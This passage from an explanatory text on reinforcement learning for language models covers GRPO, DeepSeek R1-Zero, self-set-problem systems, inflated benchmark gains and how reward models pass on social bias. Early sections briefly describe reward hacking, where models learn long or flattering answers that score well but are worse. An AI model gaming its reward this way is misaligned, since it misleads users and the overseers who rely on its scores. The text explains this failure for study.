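P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts a probability of 0.73 that raters prefer the first. If they do prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. After training to reduce this loss, the reward model can score millions of new answers without further human work, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point. OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT in 2022. The raters' comparisons are a form of label, and the reward model can pick up the raters'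 prejudices from them.

A reward model is only an approximation, and long training tends to exploit its errors. For example, a language model may learn to give long or flattering answers because they score well even when they are worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The alternative is a verifiable reward, computed by a fixed check. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Such checks are harder to fool, but they work only for tasks with a checkable result.

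### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. The older PPO algorithm estimates the baseline with a second network, often about as large as the language model itself. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer's advantage, which takes the place of G − b above, is:

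A = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and a checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the first and fourth answers more likely and every token of the second and third less likely.

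This calculation divides by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than that number, another common convention, would give advantages of ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, the group size and the variety of rewards among the factors that affect how informative the advantages are.

If only one of the four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions the model sometimes, but not always, solves.

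GRPO also limits how much the model gains from changing its probabilities in one round. With a limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 counts in full, but raising it further adds nothing. A separate penalty discourages large departures from an earlier version of the model.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the algorithm can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive a reward of 0, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

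### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of verifiable rewards is R1-Zero, a model described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked human solutions. At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. It was rewarded separately for a correct result and for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because of reward hacking.

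During 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. The answers also became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although no one had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

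R1-Zero was hard to use, however. It mixed Chinese and English within an answer, and its reasoning was difficult to read. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on written examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The scores show what these stages changed:

| Test (%) | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
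| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Adding demonstrations and learned preferences to the training hardly affected the model's performance in mathematics, but greatly improved how well it followed instructions and answered general questions. DeepSeek could make a strong problem-solver with verifiable rewards alone, but needed these additions to make a useful chatbot.

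DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that such rewards are feasible only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust. Another language model produced the data for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward by comparing 66,000 pairs of answers, so even a learned preference need not come directly from people.

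### Systems that set their own problems

R1-Zero still needed questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by having one model both set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, it may have to predict the output from the program and its input. Running the code in Python supplies the correct answer.

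The model receives a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle. For setting one, it receives 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none do. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved twice earns 0.75 and one solved only once earns 0.875. The reward is thus highest for puzzles that are only just solvable, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

Training began with a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that specialises in code, and a single example program that returns its input unchanged. The average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths tests. The combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-collected problems. Several models trained on human maths problems still did better at maths, with averages of up to 45.8. The gain was also smaller with a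 weaker starting model, Llama 3.1, which improved by only 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human problems.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and dispensed with the outside checker. They made two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is:

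1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 when nine do, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven answers agreed.

After three rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points across seven maths tests. But the majority answer, which is used as the label, can be wrong. If six of ten answers to a question are 15 and the correct answer is 12, training rewards the model for answering 15. The accuracy of the labels, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. The model's performance dropped sharply in the fourth round.

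Wrong labels do not fully explain the drop, because smaller models began to decline when their labels were still about 70% accurate. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found two further causes. By the fifth round, only 39.5% of R-Zero's questions made sense, down from 76.5%, and the rest had missing conditions or contradictions. The filter made this worse because it selects questions that produce moderate disagreement, as nonsensical questions tend to do. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample.

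Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did harm by training the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model scored 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the set with repaired ones.

The paper's method, R-Quest, teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions and gives the Challenger no reward for repeating a type of question. After ten rounds, R-Zero was 11.57 points below the model it started from, and R-Quest was 5.75 points above it. But R-Quest's Solver used labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to learn to recognise invalid questions. The loop lasted longer because it received this outside information.

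Other researchers have extended the idea beyond maths puzzles. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to use a search engine to answer questions they set themselves, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver.

### How much of the gain is real

Reported gains from reinforcement learning can be overstated. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, identify unequal budgets as one cause. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If researchers give the trained model eight attempts and the original model one, they will find a large gain even if training did not improve the model.

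Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, averaging 32 separate attempts at each problem. These are the results for AIME 2024, in per cent:

| Model | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Some scores fell a lot and others barely changed. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and random variation alone can shift a score by 3 to 5 points.

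Another cause is that models may have seen the test problems during pretraining. The researchers gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and asked them to complete it and answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, but none in AIME 2025, which suggests that it had memorised much of MATH-500.

Both concerns apply to the self-teaching systems, which used Qwen models and were tested partly on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, the Absolute Zero model improved from 3.3% to 10.0%, or from one problem to three, while R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model fell from 10.3% to 9.6%. Measured gains also vary between testers. Li and colleagues used the same seven maths tests as Huang and colleagues but found that R-Zero improved the 4-billion-weight model by at most 2.9 points, less than half the 6.49 first reported. The results differ mainly because Li and colleagues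 measured a higher score for the model before training.

R1-Zero's gain of 62 points is far too large for random variation to explain. Tu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards work, and object only to how researchers measure the benefit. One drawback they report is that a 14-billion-weight model trained to reason by reinforcement learning left 103 factual questions unanswered, compared with 1,136 for an ordinary version, but was slightly less accurate on the questions both attempted (10.0% against 12.5%).

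Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them better at selecting answers they could already produce. Sceptics point out that the original model often catches up when given enough attempts. Others have found that longer training with periodic resets leads to solutions that the original model does not reach in any number of attempts. The answer probably depends on the subject and the length of training. The question matters for social bias because a method that only selects among existing answers has fewer ways to replace what a model learned in pretraining.

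### Reinforcement learning in late 2026

By late 2026, verifiable rewards were the standard way to teach models mathematical and other reasoning, according to *LongZero* (2026), and researchers were trying to reduce the need for human-written problems.

Progress in coding has been easier to see. In 2025, DeepSeek had made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because running the tests took too long. By October 2026, Alibaba was training agents on software tasks lasting several hours, as Daws (2026) reports in *Alibaba details QwenGyre to accelerate extreme-horizon agent training*. Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026) describes a coding model that the company RadixArk made from Qwen3.8-27B using reinforcement learning alone. After training, its scores rose from 5.6 to 12.0 on Terminal Bench 4.1, a test of command-line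 work, from 42.2 to 46.2 on DeepSWE, and from 91.3 to 94.7 on SWE Bench Pro v2. RadixArk used the better of two runs for each score, which could explain part of the smaller gains.

Some systems now also choose what to practise. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that an Induction Labs model, trained on experience it had found for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks excluded from its training.

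Most office work has no fixed way to check whether it is right, and companies are now trying to extend reinforcement learning to it. Paper Instruments (2026) designed a separate reward for each task for *Ultramarine 1 Flash*, a model for finance, law and consulting. The model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than its starting model across six tests of such work. These rewards depend on somebody's view of what makes, for example, a good legal memo, so they reintroduce the judgement that verifiable rewards leave out.

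In robotics, each trial takes real time and can damage the machine. Engineers therefore often train a policy in a simulator, where thousands of virtual robots can fall over without damage, and then transfer it to a real robot. They randomly vary friction, weight and lighting so that the policy does not depend on the simulator's exact settings. The reward is usually a formula, such as forward speed minus a penalty for energy use and falls. Such a formula can work well for walking, but a robot that helps people also needs a reward for helping them properly, which is much harder to write down.

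### The human inputs that remain

These systems differ in what people still provide:

| System | Starting model | Source of the problems | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | Pretrained | Prompts from users or developers | A model of people's preferences |
| R1-Zero | Pretrained | About 80,000 collected questions | Reference answers and program tests |
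| Absolute Zero | Pretrained | Itself, within three types of puzzle | Python |
| R-Zero | Pretrained | Itself, when told to write competition maths | A majority vote of its own answers |
| R-Quest | Pretrained | Itself, with repeated and invalid questions discouraged | A majority vote, after training on another model's labels |

AlphaZero needs the least human input. People designed its network and search and gave it the rules of the game, which define the legal moves and the result. Few tasks outside games have such complete rules.

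For R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions, all in Chinese or English. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. What a model practises therefore depends partly on which answers can be checked. Paper Instruments notes that coding has consistently had the largest share of such training.

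"Zero data" in the names and descriptions of these language models refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. Absolute Zero and R-Zero begin with a model already trained on a huge amount of human text. R1-Zero began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of those web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's base model may have learned from another AI system's worked solutions, even though DeepSeek gave R1-Zero none.

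## The view that learning from experience leaves human prejudice behind

R1-Zero and the systems that set their own problems began as models trained on human text. Some researchers want future systems to rely far less on such text and learn mainly from the results of their own actions. If prejudice comes from human writing and human ratings, a system that used little of either should be less prejudiced.

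The best-known case for learning from experience comes from David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data and human ratings both limit what a system can learn.

### The case against human data and ratings

In their view, imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks but probably not better than people at most important ones. Most of the good data that could still improve a strong system has been used or soon will be, and existing text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more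 by reinforcement learning, using software that checks every step.

Ratings have a different weakness, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". An expert who scores a chatbot's health advice is predicting whether it will work, and nobody checks that prediction against the outcome. A system trained on such scores cannot learn a strategy that the raters undervalue. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with move 37 from a game in the 2016 match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. Expert commentators were sure that AlphaGo's move was a mistake, but it proved key to the program's victory. Human raters might have marked the move down, and training on their ratings would then have made such moves rarer.

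### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from what happens after the system acts. They call these grounded rewards and give examples from everyday life and science:

| Goal | Judgement in advance | Measured consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Better health | An expert rates the advice | Resting heart rate, sleep and activity |
| Learning a language | An expert rates the teaching | Exam results |
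| A stronger material | An expert rates the proposed experiment | Tensile strength in a simulation |
| A better cake | An expert rates the recipe | The person who ate it reports whether it was tasty |

As the cake example shows, a grounded reward can still come from a person, but that person reports a result instead of predicting one.

A single measurement rarely captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the choice of reward. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network selects and combines measurements into a reward for that goal. The network is then adjusted based on the user's satisfaction.

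Suppose an assistant can recommend either of two fitness plans (the numbers are invented). Plan A raises a woman's daily steps by 30% but cuts her sleep by 10%. Plan B raises her steps by 10% and her sleep by 5%. If steps and sleep are each weighted 0.5, plan A earns a reward of 10 and plan B earns 7.5, so the assistant learns to recommend plan A. When she complains of tiredness, the network changes the weights to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep. Plan A now earns 2 and plan B earns 6.5. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of correction to fix many badly chosen rewards before they do serious harm, though they concede that it guarantees nothing.

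### AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human games

The main experiment behind this view is older. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, mostly by amateurs. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned only by self-play, using the method that AlphaZero later extended to chess and shogi. The researchers then tested both on games between professionals, along with a larger version of AlphaGo Zero:

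| | Trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Larger AlphaGo Zero, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted (%) | 54.3 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The error is a squared difference, and a network that rated every position as even would score 0.25. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at judging who was winning.

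The network trained on human games played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that reinforcement learning can do much better than methods relying on human expertise. That is right for Go, but the human-trained network in this comparison only imitated human play. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, learned from human games first, then improved by reinforcement learning and beat top professionals 60–0. So training on human games did not limit a program to human level if it could also learn from results. The larger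 AlphaGo Zero did beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, but Master also used features of the game that its designers had chosen by hand, so the human games may not explain the defeat.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered some human ideas, as AlphaZero did with chess openings. It found several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later came to favour new variations.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

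Both men now run companies built on this view. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026), it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. By September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. Writing for Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will learn without pretraining or imitation, "in a world built to teach it".

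Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They want to build an agent that keeps learning for as long as people use it, unlike today's chatbots, whose weights generally stay fixed after release. Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs.

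The two companies differ over simulated worlds. In an August 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generates, "a big mistake". He argued that the world is so complex that any simulation of it is "microscopic". AlphaGo could plan its moves because its designers knew the rules of Go exactly, and few other activities have known rules. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. Engineers training a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first have to work out what useful echo data looks like, so the drone would again depend on human expertise. He accepts simulators only if the agent builds them from its own experience and corrects them when they turn out wrong.

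That objection applies to a world built by Ineffable's engineers and to systems such as R-Zero, whose designers told it to write competition maths. It is weaker where a program can check the answers, as The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* points out about maths and code, and strongest where the subject is people. Sutton told the podcast that nobody can make synthetic data about what goes on in other people's minds. A simulated job market, for example, would contain its designers' assumptions about how men and women behave at work, and a system trained in it would learn those assumptions as facts.

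Sutton said in the same interview that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed said that agents should learn about human culture as part of their experience. An agent that did so would also encounter the prejudices in that culture.

### Limited ideas and social prejudice

Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to imitate people may inherit "flawed assumptions or inherent biases", but the examples that follow are all theories about the physical world. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these theories by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same.

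Experience can correct a limited idea when the idea leads to worse results. A Go player who never considers a good move loses games. But prejudice about a social group might not worsen results by the measure in use. An employer who turns away capable women can do just as well if enough capable men apply, and a shop whose customers are prejudiced may sell more by sharing their prejudice. In such cases, a system can learn from consequences for years without any pressure to drop the prejudice.

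Go avoids this difficulty in two ways. No player belongs to a social group that the program could treat worse, and nobody disputes who won. Even the second point took some care. The scoring rules people use are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so the designers trained AlphaGo Zero with a stricter version that a program can always apply. Other tasks compare with Go as follows:

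| Task | Are social groups involved? | Is there an agreed measure of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | No | Yes, the rules |
| Formal mathematical proof | No | Yes, a proof checker |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, speakers have different accents | Mostly, the words spoken |
| Lending | Yes | No |
| Hiring | Yes | No |
| Conversation | Yes | No |

Speech recognition falls in between. People can usually agree on what a speaker said, but a system rewarded for average accuracy can still perform poorly for speakers with a minority accent.

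Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a plain fact, but people disagree about whether lending should aim for the highest profit, the fewest defaults or the most people with a loan they can afford. A lender also has no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

In hiring, even separating a consequence from a judgement is hard. A supervisor's rating after a year counts as grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the supervisor has seen the work, but a prejudiced supervisor will produce a biased reward. Objective measurements can also mislead. Cost is the first item on Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards, and using it led the hospital program studied by Obermeyer and colleagues to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

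Conversation has no fixed goal. User satisfaction is the obvious measure of success, but some users will be more satisfied with an answer that confirms their prejudices.

Letting users adjust the reward helps most when the user is also the person affected, as with the fitness plans. But when a company uses a system to choose staff, the company is the user. The proposal gives rejected applicants no way to change the weights, even though they are most likely to notice unfair treatment.

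Silver and Sutton recognise part of this gap. They list past successes of reinforcement learning in backgammon, poker, StarCraft and the cooling of data centres, and say that these systems did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They expect grounded rewards to make that possible, but this is a prediction that Ineffable's first result may not test. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gives a 33% chance that the result will come in games or simulated environments, an 18% chance that it will come in mathematics, and a 23% chance that there will be no result by the end of 2028.

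### What a demonstration would need

A version of the AlphaGo Zero experiment for hiring would train one system to imitate recruiters' past decisions and another, from random weights, on how well the people it hired did their jobs. Suppose 200 capable people apply from each of two groups, and the systems hire this many of them (again, the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B | Capable applicants hired | Gap between groups |
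|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recruiters | 160 | 100 | 65% | 30 points |
| Learns from results, outcome 1 | 190 | 110 | 75% | 40 points |
| Learns from results, outcome 2 | 150 | 150 | 75% | 0 points |

In both outcomes, the system that learns from results beats the imitator, as AlphaGo Zero did, and makes some decisions that differ from the recruiters'. A reward that counts capable people hired would be 300 in both. Only the second outcome would support the claim that experience removes prejudice, and the researchers would have to compare the groups to tell which had occurred.

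The researchers would also need a way to identify capable people that does not rely on the opinions suspected of bias, and it would have to cover applicants whom recruiters would have rejected. Since people disagree about what makes a good employee, the result should hold under several reasonable definitions. The researchers should also check for stereotyped associations, because a system could hire equal numbers of men and women and still steer women towards junior posts.

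Starting from random weights would be the hardest requirement to meet. AlphaGo Zero's early moves were random, and losing those games harmed nobody. An employer cannot hire at random millions of times until a system improves. In practice the system would have to start from people's past decisions, a model pretrained on text people wrote, or a simulator built on people's assumptions.

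## The view that reinforcement learning takes on the bias of its reward

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely, whatever the reward measures. If answers that favour one social group receive slightly higher rewards, training makes the system more likely to give such an answer again each time it gives one. A system can therefore become biased without copying any human decisions, and its bias can be much larger than the flaw in the reward that caused it.

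### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers who train a chatbot with a reward model usually maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × average of ln(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability the trained model gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. The second average measures how far training has moved the model, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This requires r − β ln(π/π₀) to be the same for every answer to a prompt, where r is the answer's reward. Solving for π gives the standard formula:

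π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) has the same formula, with β in place of 1/β.

With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the first by e^(difference in reward/β). Suppose a user asks for a story about an engineer, and the starting model is equally likely to write about a man or a woman. If stories about men earn 0.1 more and β is 0.05, the odds rise from 1 to e², or 7.4, and 88% of the stories will be about men. The table gives the percentage for other starting points and penalties:

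| Stories about men before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6 | 40.5 | 64.9 | 97.4 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| 80% | 81.6 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

When raters choose the story about a man in 52.5% of comparisons, a reward model learns a reward difference of 0.1. A model pretrained on text with that share of men would write about men 52.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning gives the same result only if β is 1 and the starting odds are even. A smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference, just as a low temperature exaggerates the frequencies in a text. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so these percentages describe the policy that training moves towards.

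The formula also shows that only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a widely used reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This shift has no effect if it applies equally to every answer, because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. A preference among the answers does have an effect, as in this invented example:

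| | Score of a warm answer | Score of a direct answer | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions a woman | 1.0 | 0.9 | 88% warm |
| Prompt mentions a man | 1.4 | 1.5 | 88% direct |

The higher scores in the second row make no difference, but the model learns to answer men and women differently. GRPO can make a slight preference count as much as a large one, because it divides each score's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as when two of four answers to a maths question are right.

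*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed how far raising a score can change pictures. An image generator turns random noise into a picture. The researchers left the generator's weights alone and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score from a reward model. This is not reinforcement learning, but it shows which features the reward model scores highly. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", did not mention race, and the starting noise produced a person of a particular race and gender.

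Among people who had not originally looked White, a classifier judged 89.2% to be White after the adjustment with a reward model called HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who had looked White nearly always stayed White. The reward appears to be the cause, because people mostly stayed non-White when the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it. If any change to the carefully chosen noise were enough to bring back the generator's usual, mostly White, faces, lowering the score would have done so too. A fourth reward model, PickScore, raised the share of sexualised or otherwise unsafe pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

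### Comparisons are labels

A reward model learns to score answers from comparisons between them. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it by supervised learning on pairs of answers, each labelled with the rater's choice, using the same cross-entropy loss as the lender's model. If 60 of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The scores therefore reflect the raters' choices, which are a proxy for the quality of the answers, as medical cost was for illness, whether the raters were judging accuracy, politeness or how well an answer fitted their prejudices.

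The reward also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 90 of the 100 raters belong to one group and 54 of them choose A, while nine of the other ten choose B. A wins by 55 votes to 45, which gives it a score advantage of 0.20. At a β of 0.05, a model that started with even odds would give answer A 98% of the time, although most of the smaller group preferred B.

### The model underneath the reward model

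The raters' choices do not fully determine the scores, because a reward model also keeps some of what the language model it is built on learned in pretraining. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

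The researchers then compared how the models ranked two sets of words that psychologists use. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The difference was medium-sized (d of 0.40 to 0.43). The underlying language models differed in the same way before they became reward models.

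Different developers might have used different comparisons, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Only the starting model differed, so it must have caused the gap.

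Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but in runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. A gap also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

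Agency and communion are not social groups, and the study did not test how the reward models treat men and women. But people stereotypically associate agency with men and communion with women, so the difference could plausibly affect texts such as job references. More generally, pretraining can enter the formula twice, through the starting probabilities π₀ and through the reward r, so neither a strict nor a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps pretraining bias out.

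### What reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of Americans in 60 demographic groups, using questions from Pew Research surveys. For each question, Elle turned the scores of the possible answers into probabilities and measured how far these were from a group's actual answers. When the options have an order, the measure is:

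alignment = 1 − distance/(number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the options are "agree", "unsure" and "disagree". If the reward model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% and the group's answers are 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance is 0.6 and the alignment is 0.7.

The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Their scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with strong political views. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Part of the difference between groups may be an artefact, because a reward model that gives every option a similar score produces nearly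 equal probabilities, which are closest to the answers of groups whose members disagree with each other. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Opinions have no correct answer, so tests of stereotypes are easier to interpret. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including five leading reward models that they examined in depth. One test, StereoSet, gives a short context and two possible continuations, one of which fits a stereotype and one of which goes against it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of pairs in which the second continuation scores higher, divided by the number in which it does not. These are the results for Skywork-8B, one of the five:

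| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Pairs in which the anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 0.416 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall result looks neutral because opposing preferences cancel out. All five models leaned towards gender stereotypes and four towards occupational ones, while all five leaned against religious stereotypes and four against racial ones. The evidence on religion is weak, since only one of the five results differed clearly from chance.

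Among the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider set, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none leaned significantly against either kind. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven leaned against them. Of the models with a score on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, the seven that leaned against racial stereotypes ranked highest. However, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the underlying language model predicted racial bias better than benchmark rank did. That finding fits the retraining experiment by Christian and colleagues.

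A model can also appear biased on one test but not on another. WinoGender compares sentences about workers that differ only in a pronoun. ArmoRM-8B had almost no overall preference between "he" and "she" on this test, yet it had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. A model can favour "she" for some jobs and "he" for others without preferring either overall, so the lack of an overall preference does not rule out stereotyping.

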